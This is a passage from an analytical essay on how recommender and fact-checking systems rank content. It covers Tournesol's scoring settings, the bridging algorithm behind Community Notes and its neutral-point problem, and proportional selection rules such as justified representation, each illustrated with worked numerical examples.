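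The developers could tighten the cap, for example to 0.01. The attack on the good video would then lower its score by 0.028 instead of 0.28, but ten honest supporters would raise the score to only 0.02. In its 2024 paper on Solidago, the team tested this trade-off with simulated contributors and found that resisting fake accounts reduces accuracy somewhat. How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on the number of fake accounts, which anyone running a simulation has to assume. Real attackers can also read the published code and choose the videos where their votes will do the most damage.

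### A small community

By 2024 Tournesol had more than 10,000 users, who had made over 190,000 comparisons, or about 19 each. It doesn't seem to have grown much since. Its browser extension, which shows the site's recommendations on YouTube, had 2,227 active users on Firefox at the start of 2025, according to Firefox Stats. ExtScope's *Tournesol Extension* lists about 3,000 users in June 2026 and no growth that week. By contrast, people were already watching a billion hours of YouTube videos a day in 2019, 70% of it recommended by YouTube's algorithm.

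The community is so small that it has never compared most of what people watch. Its members also chose to join, and the email rule gives the most trust to people at recognised institutions. Vouching lets others in, but people mostly vouch for people they know, so newcomers probably resemble existing members. The site asks contributors for demographic data, which could reveal who is missing, but the pipeline doesn't use this data to reweight votes.

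The developers reply that the alternatives are worse. Hoang and colleagues point out that private groups or governments design most recommenders on their own and train them on data full of fake accounts. Tournesol at least lets anyone take part. This is a good argument for using trusted judgments over raw clicks, but it doesn't show that these contributors represent everyone else.

The founding paper also has a narrower aim that fits the membership better. It argues that platforms have taken over decisions about which messages to spread from journalists, teachers and public health officials, and it proposes giving these "intermediate bodies" a way to make those decisions as fast as an algorithm does. If Tournesol is meant to represent what teachers and health officials would recommend, it matters less that many of its members have university addresses. But in that case its scores are closer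 to an editorial board's opinion than to the public's, and a platform that adopted them should say so.

### Videos that are right but divisive

In the 2024 paper, the team found that a stricter quantile lowers the scores of politicised videos and of videos on topics such as meat. This is because the rule gives a negative score to a video that seven in ten people support and three in ten oppose. Many people would welcome that for a partisan rant, but an accurate video about the greenhouse gases that cattle produce may be just as divisive, and 30% of raters disliking it is poor evidence that it is wrong.

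Tournesol's separate criteria are a partial answer, since a divisive video could score low on the main question and high on reliability. The developers also have a reason to care about objections, because one of their optional criteria is whether a video is safe to recommend "to all sorts of viewers" with little risk of misunderstanding. A video that makes a fifth of its audience angrier may do harm even if it is accurate.

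However, Solidago uses the same default settings for every criterion. Reliability scores also use the 20% quantile, so a minority who dislike the cattle video's conclusion can lower its reliability score by calling it misleading. A cautious quantile makes sense for deciding what to show everyone, but for questions of fact, the median score from people who know the subject would probably be more accurate.

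The quantile also doesn't depend on who the objectors are. Two objectors out of ten have the same effect whether they belong to one political camp or have nothing in common. Community Notes, by contrast, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

### Who chooses the settings?

Each of these numbers gives some power to whoever sets it. If the developers replaced the 20% quantile with the median, the score of the video that seven in ten people support would rise from −0.125 to 0.4 without anyone changing their mind. They could also admit or exclude thousands of voters by adding a university to the list of trusted domains or removing one.

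The developers' main answer is openness. Their code is public, as are nearly all their discussions of bugs and new features, and anyone can download the public ratings. Solidago is also modular, so a critic can replace one step without changing the others. Tournesol's package includes a trust rule that gives every account equal trust, so critics can see what the scores would look like without the email list. Outsiders can't reproduce the official scores exactly, because the scores depend partly on private ratings that only Tournesol's server holds. A critic who finds better settings still has to persuade the developers to use them.

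Some of the choices are also hard for contributors to recognise as choices. In 2023 one developer asked another on GitHub whether they should measure a score's uncertainty by a drop in likelihood or by a more standard 90% confidence interval. The answer affects how strongly each person's vote influences a video's score. The exchange is public, but most people who compare videos on the site would need a statistician to explain that effect.

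## Does agreement between opposing groups show that information is good?

*Bridging* ranks content higher when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Unlike Tournesol's quantile, it takes account of who the supporters and objectors are. Ovadya (2022) proposed in *Bridging-Based Ranking* that platforms use it to order their feeds. X and Meta already use it to decide which corrections to show under posts.

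### Approval from both sides

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines the goal of bridging as an increase in "mutual understanding and trust across divides", which allows productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. Platforms can't measure that directly, so the usual signal is *diverse approval*, meaning that people who would normally disagree with an item's author approve of the item anyway. This differs from showing people more posts by the other side, which may make relations worse. Ovadya and Thorburn report a common view that diverse approval is associated with accuracy and good faith, but they concede that the evidence is limited.

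If a platform knows which group each person belongs to, it can score an item by its approval in the group that approves of it least. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for two groups.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall approval | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article X | 90% | 20% | 69% | 20% |
| Article Y | 65% | 60% | 63.5% | 60% |

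More people like X, but Y has the higher bridging score. The sizes of the groups don't affect the score, so 300 people can keep down the score of an article that most of the other 700 like. The result depends heavily on how the platform chooses the groups. If it had split the same 1,000 people at random, X would score about 69% and come first. Polis, a tool for large public consultations, sorts participants into two to five clusters according to how they vote, so the groups don't have to be chosen in advance.

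A platform can also rate users this way. YourView, a site that ran before Australia's 2013 election, gave users more credibility when people who disagreed with them supported their comments. A platform can also predict approval instead of collecting it. In one of the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, a language model picked political posts that it predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would value.

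### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes began with something close to majority voting. According to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters said so. On 28 February 2022 the company switched to bridging. The new method has no fixed groups. It treats each rating as a number, with 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and models it as a sum:

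rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

- The *rater intercept* measures how generous this rater is in general.
- The *note intercept* measures how helpful people find the note once the other terms have explained what they can. X uses this number as the note's score.
- The *rater factor* and *note factor* are polarity factors, which place the rater and the note on an axis of disagreement. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

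The software has no information about anyone's politics. It searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, which puts people who rate alike close together. X also penalises large values so that a few ratings don't influence the model too much. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026), this penalty is five times heavier for intercepts than for factors. The model therefore attributes a note's support to viewpoint where it can, and the note gets a high intercept only if viewpoint doesn't account for enough of that support.

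X shows a note to the public if its intercept reaches 0.40, and classes it as unhelpful if the intercept is below −0.05. X also applies other conditions. For example, at least four people on each side of zero must have rated the note helpful (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Gaming Consensus*).

For a single note, the calculation amounts to drawing a straight line. Put the raters' factors along the bottom of a graph and their ratings up the side. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note factor, and its height at zero, minus the overall mean and the rater intercept, is the note intercept. Suppose a note has 90 raters at −0.5 and ten at +0.5, and that the mean and rater intercept add up to 0.3 for all of them. Leaving the penalties aside, two notes might compare like this:

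| | Rating from the 90 | Rating from the ten | Average rating | Height at zero | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Note 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Note 2 has the higher average because the larger side rates it highly, but only Note 1's intercept exceeds 0.40. Another thousand raters at −0.5 who rate Note 2 highly would raise its average but leave its intercept at 0.3.

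In January 2025, X was showing only 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes that people had written, while 88.1% still had the status "needs more ratings". Meta's system works on the same principle. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a note appears only if people who have disagreed about earlier notes agree that it is helpful.

### Where is the neutral point?

A note's score is the height of its line at zero, so it depends on which raters are at zero. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) shows that ratings can't determine which raters those are. In the paper's simplest case, a rating equals the note's quality plus the rater's position times the note's leaning. Three raters have positions of −0.5 (a little to the left), 0 (neutral) and 2 (far to the right). Note A has a quality of 0.8 and leans left (−1), while note B has a quality of 0.6 and leans right (+1).

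| Rater's position | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 | 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 |

Now suppose someone moves the neutral point 1 to the right, so that the same raters stand at −1.5, −1 and 1. All six ratings stay the same if A's quality is now −0.2 and B's is 1.6. For instance, the first rater's rating of A is −0.2 + 1.5, which is still 1.3. But B now ranks well above A.

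On the graph, A's line slopes down, B's slopes up, and they cross at 0.1. If we put the neutral point to the left of 0.1, we conclude that A is better, and if we put it to the right, that B is, but the ratings fit both conclusions equally well.

Community Notes still gives a single answer because of its penalties. The penalty on rater factors is smallest when the raters' positions average zero, so it pulls the neutral point towards the average rater. The penalty on note intercepts pulls it back. Gamba and colleagues prove that the standard method therefore places the neutral point part of the way from true neutrality to the average rater. The proof assumes, among other things, that notes don't lean left or right on average and that a note's quality is unrelated to its leaning. In their simulations with equal penalties and only slightly skewed raters, the neutral point moved about halfway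 to the average rater. If the average rater is at 0.5, the neutral point lands near 0.25, and a quarter of each note's leaning is added to its intercept. The method ranks every possible set of notes correctly only if the average rater is neutral. Condorcet's jury theorem has a similar weakness, since a majority is reliable only if its members tend to be right.

The penalties help determine whose view defines quality. A very heavy penalty on rater factors puts the neutral point at the average rater, so the notes that raters like most on average rank first. A very heavy penalty on note intercepts keeps the neutral point close to true neutrality, but it also shrinks every score. X's heavier penalty on intercepts should therefore help, although the theory leaves out the filters and extra models that X adds to the basic formula.

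A second theorem covers every method that uses only ratings. For any two notes with different leanings, some choice of neutral point reverses their correct order without changing any rating. The method must therefore give the same order in both cases and be wrong in one of them, however many ratings it uses.

Both theorems assume that each note has a true quality and that a neutral rater would recognise it. Gamba and colleagues accept that there may be no such rater. In that case, a platform that picks a neutral point is choosing whose standard to apply. Even on factual questions, the people who judge accurately needn't be in the political middle. If one side has largely accepted a false claim about vaccines, the raters who judge notes about it by their accuracy will mostly be on the other side.

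Gamba and colleagues suggest several ways to handle this problem. Experts could grade a sample of notes, which would set the neutral point at the experts' own viewpoint. The platform could use signs of quality other than ratings, such as whether a note cites sources, though writers would soon learn to add links. It could also require high ratings from both sides. Only a good note with little leaning can get these, and the position of the neutral point hardly matters for such a note. This avoids the problem by leaving the other notes unranked. Neither A nor B would pass, since the rater on the far right gives A −1.2 and the rater on the left gives B 0.1. The platform would therefore avoid publishing the wrong note, but it wouldn't publish A either.

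### A second line of disagreement

Even with the right neutral point, a single axis can't represent every disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos added a second factor for each rater and note to X's basic model, then refitted it to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million people. The first axis looks like left against right. They interpret the second, which is largely independent of the first, as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and statistics offices.

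Adding a factor never makes the model fit existing ratings worse, so the researchers tested how well it predicted ratings it hadn't seen. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 without factors, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. When they shuffled the ratings at random, two factors predicted no better than none. They also estimated raters' positions from eight topics and used them to predict ratings of notes about COVID and Ukraine. The second factor reduced the error by more than the first did, so it reflects something about people that holds across subjects.

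The label "trust in institutions" is less certain than the existence of the axis. It is based mainly on Ukraine and COVID being the topics furthest out on the axis, and on both topics people disagree about whether to believe official sources as well as about politics. The axis that carried over between topics may not be exactly the same one. Raters' region or language also explains a small part of their positions on it.

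Among notes that have at least 100 ratings and barely divide left from right, X published 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. A note in the second group might correct a claim about a vaccine by citing a health agency. On both the left and the right, people who trust the agency would find the note helpful and people who distrust it would not. With one axis, such a note looks only slightly divisive and not very helpful, and X can't tell that people at one end of the second axis support it.

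This doesn't show that X is wrong to leave these notes out. Some may be worse notes. Their intercepts are also low in the version with two axes, so adding an axis without changing the rule wouldn't get them published. X would have to decide which divides a note has to bridge. Requiring agreement across both divides would be stricter than the present rule, while accepting agreement across either would be more lenient. X says in its documentation that it uses one axis to avoid overfitting. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, add that extra axes might pick up differences in tone or humour, which nobody needs to bridge.

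The minority who supply most of the ratings also have a large influence on where these axes lie. The most active 10% gave 61.5% of all ratings, and the most active 1% gave 23.1%. The Gini index is 0.718, where 0 means everyone rates equally often and 1 means one person gives every rating. If these people aren't typical, the model may be bridging disagreements among enthusiasts. Authors also favour their own side, with 71.2% of notes falling on the same side of the first axis as their author.

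In small languages, a note can also fail to win over both sides because too few people rate it. The 1,921 notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76% of them, compared with 10.85% overall. Andreou and Sirivianos calculate that X would have published 11.68% of the Greek notes if they had been rated as often as other notes. Of the ten language communities they examined, only Hindi remained below the overall rate after the same adjustment. The rule therefore doesn't seem to penalise most small languages, which mainly need more raters. Lowering the threshold for them instead would be risky, because a coordinated group needs fewer members to succeed in a small community.

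### When raters respond to the system

Staged agreement between opponents is weak evidence that information is good. Selvam and colleagues simulated coordinated rating on X's real data and found that up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. The simulation covered the basic formula but not X's other safeguards. X has since added a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X asked contributors to give. X withholds the note if its score from all ratings is much higher.

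Campaigns can also aim to remove a note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate one note as unhelpful. About a day later, the note was no longer public. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

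Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes displayed on X from late 2022 to mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if the post was about health or politics, or came from an account with many followers. When X displayed a note, the number of ratings rose by 39%. Most raters became more favourable, but those who had usually disagreed with the note's author became less favourable, especially towards notes that later disappeared. These opponents gave only 7.9% of the ratings in the hours around display.

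Chuai and colleagues then ran X's algorithm again without the opponents' ratings, and the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most. They conclude that partisan or strategic rating explains the disappearances more than poor quality does. But removing a note's critics will raise its score whether their criticism is partisan or sound, and bridging is designed to take such critics into account. The opponents also turned against notes with high-quality sources, which is better evidence of partisanship. The data can't show whether they disagreed honestly or coordinated their ratings.

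Raters may also agree because they have to match the system's verdicts before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that after X introduced this requirement, the share of their ratings that minority raters gave to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. Over twelve weeks, the chance of getting a helpful note rose by about 9 points more for uncontroversial posts than for controversial ones.

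### What the agreement is evidence of

The switch to bridging in 2022 let researchers compare it with majority voting. Bertani and colleagues asked ten outside evaluators to judge 160 notes, half from before the switch and half from after. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Contributors also became less clearly divided into two camps, while negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. People may have begun to judge notes on their merits or may have learned what the system rewarded, as with the later shift among minority raters. Bridging also classified fewer notes than majority voting would have. Chuai and colleagues cite other studies that found the notes X displayed were generally accurate.

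There is good reason to expect agreement between opposing groups to indicate good information. Suppose the left approves of a good left-leaning note 80% of the time and the right 40%, while the left approves of a bad one 50% of the time and the right 5%. Suppose also that the two sides judge independently.

| | If the note is good | If the note is bad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left approves | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
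| The right approves | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Both approve | 32% | 2.5% | 12.8 |
| They don't both approve | 68% | 97.5% | 0.7 |

The right's approval is much stronger evidence than the left's, just as a witness is more convincing when she testifies against a friend. If half of these notes are good, approval from both sides raises the chance that a note is good to 93%. Without approval from both sides, the chance falls only to 41%, because even good notes usually fail to win over the other side.

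Agreement between opponents is therefore strong evidence that a note is good, but a lack of agreement is only weak evidence that it is bad. Community Notes mostly relies on agreement, since it shows the notes that both sides approve of and makes no public claim about the others. A feed that demoted every divisive article would rely on the lack of agreement, which is the weaker evidence. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, point out that bridging may neglect claims that people can check but still dispute.

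Agreement between political opponents does not show that information is good when both sides share a mistake, such as a myth about nutrition. A crowd balanced by party has the same problem. Opponents' agreement provides useful independent evidence only on subjects where politics is the main source of error.

On questions of importance or taste, agreement shows only what both sides care about. If supporters of both parties think a story about hospital waiting times matters, that is a good reason to put it on a front page that everyone sees. Their agreement doesn't show that a story is worse if only one side cares about it.

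### Bland content and the status quo

The easiest way to please both sides is to avoid anything they disagree about. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that rewarding approval from diverse groups could favour shallow content such as cat memes, and that promoting puppy videos would raise a platform's bridging figures without improving its political debate. Similarly, few people on either side will defend a scam, and in Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza.

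Dong, Thorburn and their co-authors found that more ambiguous statements did not win broader support in two large public discussions. They had expected vague wording to help, since opponents can read the same sentence differently. They used language models as raters, and measured a statement's ambiguity by how much the raters disagreed about what it would allow in specific cases. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. If this holds more widely, a platform that uses bridging is at greater risk of losing difficult subjects than of attracting empty phrases.

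Leaving those subjects without notes helps some people more than others. A politician whose supporters treat a false claim as a test of loyalty can expect them to reject any correction, so the claims that partisans defend most fiercely are the least likely to carry a note. Notes that do appear often arrive late. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) gives a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its note, while most views come in a post's first hours. ISD, a non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation, also describes a "paradox of consensus": people may trust the notes partly because they rarely appear on the most controversial posts, so covering those posts more often could reduce that trust.

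A rule that requires agreement also tends to favour what most people already accept. Thorburn and Ovadya ask whether bridging would amplify mainstream views at the expense of minority ones, and Tech Policy Press' *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* criticises bridging on democratic grounds. Suppose both main parties in a country support closing a religious minority's schools. An accurate report on what happened to the pupils may annoy supporters of both parties, while a misleading defence of the policy may please them. The report would then get a low score and the defence a high one. Members of the minority may object to the defence, but if they are spread along the main axis of disagreement, or are too few to shape it, the software won't treat them as a side whose approval is required.

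Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging doesn't mean moving everyone to a uniform centre, and that productive conflict is valuable. This is true of the goal they define, but a diverse-approval score measures only approval. An article that helps each side understand the other but irritates both would support the goal and still score badly. They recommend using several measures for this reason.

For factual corrections, a platform could also let notes qualify without agreement between opponents. Andreou and Sirivianos recommend fact-checking that doesn't depend on bridging where a language has too few raters, and Chuai and colleagues suggest that experts take the lead on high-stakes or politically charged posts. For example, a note that links to an official recall of contaminated baby milk could appear as soon as someone had confirmed the recall, without waiting 15 hours for the two sides to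 agree. The platform would then have to choose who confirms the facts, which it could avoid when it relied on bridging.

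## Should minorities get a share of the ranking?

A bridging score can rank an accurate report about a minority's schools low because neither main party likes it. But the items in a list don't all have to please the same people. A platform can choose a set in which every sizeable group finds something it approves of, much as proportional elections give smaller parties some seats. This matters most where many people see the same selection, such as the top comments under a news article or a list of trending stories, because a personal feed can already show each reader something different.

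### When a group earns a place

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, turned this idea into an exact test. Suppose *n* users each approve some items, and the platform has *k* places to fill. A selection provides *justified representation* if every group of at least *n*/*k* users who all approve the same item includes at least one user who approves a selected item.

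Suppose a newspaper has 100 readers and highlights five comments under an article about a planned bypass. Any 20 readers who agree on a comment then have a claim to one of the five places. Sixty readers support the bypass and 40 oppose it. Five comments support the bypass, five oppose it, and five are neutral and praise the article's map. The same 30 readers like all the neutral comments.

| Comments | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Total | Lowest approval rate |
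|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0% |
| Against | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0% |
| Neutral | 18 | 12 | 30 | 30% |

The newspaper could fill its five places in several ways:

| Rule | In favour | Against | Neutral | Readers who approve of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most approved | 5 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Bridging (lowest approval rate) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Justified representation, then most approved | 4 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
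| Justified representation, then bridging | 1 | 1 | 3 | 100 |
| Proportional approval voting | 3 | 2 | 0 | 100 |

Choosing the most approved comments leaves 40 opponents unrepresented, although 20 would have been enough to earn a place. Bridging does worse, leaving out 42 supporters and 28 opponents. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare this to a site for fans of two rival basketball teams where the only posts both sides like are about a man who once played for both.

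Justified representation requires one comment from each side here and leaves the other three places open. Aziz and colleagues prove that a selection satisfying justified representation always exists. One way to find it is to keep picking the comment approved by the most readers who are not yet represented. Suppose 20 readers who approve of the same comment were still unrepresented after five picks. Each pick must have represented at least 20 new readers, because otherwise the comment those 20 agreed on would have been picked instead. The five picks would then have represented all 100 readers, so these 20 could not have been left out.

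### From one place to a fair share

One place may not be enough for a large group. *Extended justified representation*, also from Aziz and colleagues, requires that if 40 of the 100 readers approve of the same two comments, at least one of those readers must approve of at least two selected comments. *Proportional approval voting*, which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in the nineteenth century, always meets this stronger test. A reader contributes 1 point for the first selected comment she approves of, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on, and the rule picks the set with the most points. A set with three comments in favour and two against scores 60 × (1 + ½ + ⅓) + 40 × (1 + ½) = 170. Four and one score 165, and five and none score 137. Finding the best set is slow when there are many items, so a large platform would have to approximate it.

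The order matters too, because a comment in fifth place gets fewer readers than one in first. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes rankings in which each group gets close to its share of the top one, top two, top three and so on. For the bypass, that could mean alternating comments for and against it, starting with one in favour.

Proportional rules also give people a reason to hide some of what they like. A reader who expects a popular comment to be chosen anyway can withhold her approval so that her other approvals count in full. *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (2021) shows that no rule can guarantee even a very weak form of proportionality and also remove every incentive to misreport.

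### What representation costs

A platform that reserves places for groups may have to drop items that score better on civility, bridging or engagement. Revel and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, measure this loss as the *price of justified representation*. The price is the highest total score of any *k* items, divided by the highest total among selections that provide justified representation. A price of 1 means that representation does not lower the total score. In the bypass example, the five most approved comments have 300 approvals and the best representative set has 280, so the price is 1.07. For bridging, the totals are 150 and 90 percentage points, so the price is 1.67.

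Requiring representation can reduce the total score by any factor if the score ignores approvals, as when software rates a comment's civility from its wording alone. Suppose a ranking has five places and readers fall into five groups of 20. Each group approves only one comment, a different one for each group, and all five are written in a dialect that the software scores at 0.001. Five other comments score 1. Representing every group requires all five dialect comments, which lowers the total from 5 to 0.005, a factor of 1,000. The factor would be larger still if the software scored the dialect lower. In such a case, the large reduction may be a reason to distrust the score. Revel and colleagues cite research showing that civility classifiers disproportionately flag comments in African-American English and comments about encounters with racism.

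If the score depends on approvals, so that a comment nobody approves of scores zero, requiring representation reduces the best possible total by at most a factor of *k*. Any comment with at least one supporter fits into some representative set, so the platform can always keep its top-scoring comment, which alone provides at least 1/*k* of that total. With ten places, this bound still allows a loss of nine-tenths of the bridging score. When the score is total approvals, the worst-case factor grows only with the square root of *k*, a result that Revel and colleagues take from *The Price of Justified Representation* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2021).

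The price is much lower when opinion divides into a few camps. If there are *g* camps, fewer than *k*, and each has an item that all its members approve, one place per camp is enough. The price is then at most *k*/(*k* − *g*), whatever score is used. With two camps, this limit is 5/3 for five places, which is the price of 1.67 above, and 1.11 for 20 places.

### A test on real comments

Revel and colleagues tested this on Remesh, a platform where people answer questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers. They used ten questions about American campus protests, each with 105 to 310 participants, and selected eight comments per question. They scored comments by total approvals, by the lowest approval rate among left, centre and right, and by a Google classifier's ratings for qualities such as reasoning and curiosity.

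| Score | Participants with nothing they approve of | The same, with justified representation | Questions where the score alone provided it | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total approvals | 18% | 5% | 3 of 10 | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval rate | 15% | 4% | 5 of 10 | 1.06 |
| Classifier | 5% | 2% | 10 of 10 | 1.18 |

Justified representation needed at most two comments, which left at least six places for the highest scorers. The classifier's figure of 1.18 overstates how much score is lost by requiring representation. Its own selections already met the test on every question, so the true figure was 1, meaning no score was lost. The 1.18 arose because the researchers' shortcut picks comments for representation first and considers the score only afterwards. But the shortcut also left out fewer people than the test allowed.

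Each participant voted on only a few comments, and Remesh's software predicted the rest of their votes. Revel and colleagues note that the software may predict more approval for longer comments, which the classifier also favours, and that this could explain some of the classifier's success. Nobody has yet tested how users respond to these selections.

### Comparing the methods

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares six methods on the same Remesh data. For each method, it measures how many people approved of none of the selected opinions, how well the best of those opinions did across political groups, how much of the range of opinion the selection covered, and how much the selection repeated itself.

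| Method | What it does well | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Most approved | finds opinions with fairly broad support | represents people no better than random choice; covers the range of opinion worst |
| Bridging | finds the most agreement across political groups | leaves out more people than the representative methods; needs to know people's politics |
| Diversity | covers the widest range with the least repetition | guarantees no group a place |
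| Justified representation | leaves few people out, even with few places | may constrain only one or two places |
| Balanced justified representation | has each opinion stand for about the same number of people | may select near-duplicates |
| Balanced and diverse | leaves the fewest out with two or three places, and repeats little | finds less agreement than bridging |

The balanced version addresses a gap in the basic test. Suppose two people approve of A and A′, a third approves of B and B′, and there are three places. Choosing A, B and B′ provides justified representation, but gives two-thirds of the people one-third of the places. The balanced version rules this out by requiring each selected item to represent an equal number of people.

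Hafid and colleagues conclude that no method is best at everything, but that their own balanced and diverse method is the best compromise for small selections. That conclusion rests mainly on two controversial questions. On four others, where almost any selection pleased most people, the balanced methods often covered the range of opinion less well than bridging did when selections were larger. The main results also held for votes from a British online citizens' assembly, but its groups had only five people and five opinions each.

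### Three kinds of pluralism

A platform also has to decide what a varied selection should achieve. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways an AI system can reflect people's differences. They wrote mainly about language models but expect the definitions to apply to other systems, and each definition suggests a different feed.

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is some evidence for it, though not conclusive evidence, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A feed of this kind would show each reasonable view of the bypass, however many people held it.
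- **Steerable pluralism** means adopting a particular view on request. A feed would show a Catholic or a socialist perspective to a user who chose it, as the sliders and agents discussed earlier try to do.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 30% of a country opposed the bypass, about 30% of the posts about it would too.

*Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (Lackner and Skowron, 2017) gives an example in which different voting rules select different winners from the same votes. There are three places and 100 voters, of whom 66 approve of *a*, *b* and *c*, 33 approve only of *d*, and one approves only of *e*. Counting approvals selects *a*, *b* and *c*, which would suit a prize shortlist chosen by experts. A proportional rule selects *a*, *b* and *d*, which is closest to distributional pluralism. Giving as many people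 as possible something they approve of selects *a*, *d* and *e*, as an Overton feed would if all three were reasonable. Lackner and Skowron think this last aim can suit deliberation, where a new view may add more than another statement of a popular one. A steerable feed could give each voter what they already like. Justified representation wouldn't guarantee *d* a place, because 33 voters are just short of a third of the total.

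All three kinds of feed have weaknesses. An Overton feed can create false balance by giving a fringe view the same space as a well-supported one, though Sorensen and colleagues suggest showing how much support each view has. A distributional feed shows harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and somebody has to choose which population it represents. A steerable feed needs limits on which views users can select, and may reduce a religion or a political tradition to a stereotype. A platform could combine them, for example by letting users steer their own feeds while showing the range of reasonable views in the comments that everyone sees.

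### Groups that agree on a falsehood

Suppose 20 of the 100 readers approve of a video claiming that prayer can replace insulin, and of nothing else in the selection. Justified representation then entitles them to a place in it, because the test counts approvals, whatever the reasons for them. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that pluralism needs limits, and that systems shouldn't give weight to every preference people express.

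The best reply is to check facts before dividing up the places in the ranking, because a group's size doesn't show whether a claim about insulin is true. The platform can remove the video and still represent the 20 readers with something else they approve of, such as a diabetic's account of being unable to afford treatment.

This makes the guarantee depend on the filter's accuracy. If the platform wrongly removes everything a group approves of, the group loses its claim to representation, and the selection can pass the test without including anything for that group. A platform could expose such cases by also running the test on the full set of items and publishing how many people lost their only representation because of the filter.

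### Who draws the groups?

Bridging usually needs the platform to define the sides or infer them from past ratings. Justified representation covers any set of users who approve of the same item, so the groups can change with the subject. Readers who split by neighbourhood over a city budget may split by team over a basketball game. The platform doesn't need to know anyone's race, religion or party. On Remesh, requiring justified representation usually improved representation for users on the left, centre and right without using political labels.

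The platform still influences which groups count. With five places, a group needs 20% of users to be guaranteed one, and with ten it needs 10%. An 8% minority has no guaranteed place until there are 13. Revel and colleagues also ask whether *n* should count every user or only those who saw the post. A minority that is large in one town may be far too small to qualify on a worldwide platform. Platforms would often have to infer approval from likes, which may not show what people approve of.

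A group can also miss out because its members like slightly different things. With 100 readers and five places, a post needs 20 supporters. If ten readers approve of one post about a closed clinic and ten others approve of a near-copy, neither has enough. Fake accounts, by contrast, can claim a place by all approving of the same comment. If 25 of them join the 100 real readers, they make up a fifth of the 125 accounts, which is enough for one place.

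### Does anyone consider the other side's view?

Giving a view a place in the ranking doesn't mean anyone will think about it. Supporters of the bypass may scroll past the opponents' comment or read it only to mock it. Justified representation doesn't require most opponents to like the comment, since one opponent's approval is enough.

The opponents still gain something, because other people see their argument and can respond to it. In *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions*, Chamberlin and Courant (1983) argue that proportional representation is distinctive because it aims to make the discussion representative as well as the decision. A minority that loses the vote on the bypass may still persuade others to add a crossing for schoolchildren.

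The platform can also make a fair hearing more likely, because justified representation usually leaves it some choice about which comment represents a group. All 40 opponents of the bypass approve of five comments against it, so the newspaper can highlight the one that supporters find most reasonable, even if few of them agree with it.

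## Should feeds serve social goals that users did not ask for?

A newspaper that highlights the most reasonable comment from the opposing side is trying to help its readers understand one another, whether or not they asked for that. Some people think large recommenders should also serve social goals, such as an informed public, less hostility between political camps, or fair access to an audience for people who seldom get one. They regard these as public goods, which a platform can't identify by adding up what each user wants to see.

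### Why individual choices may add up badly

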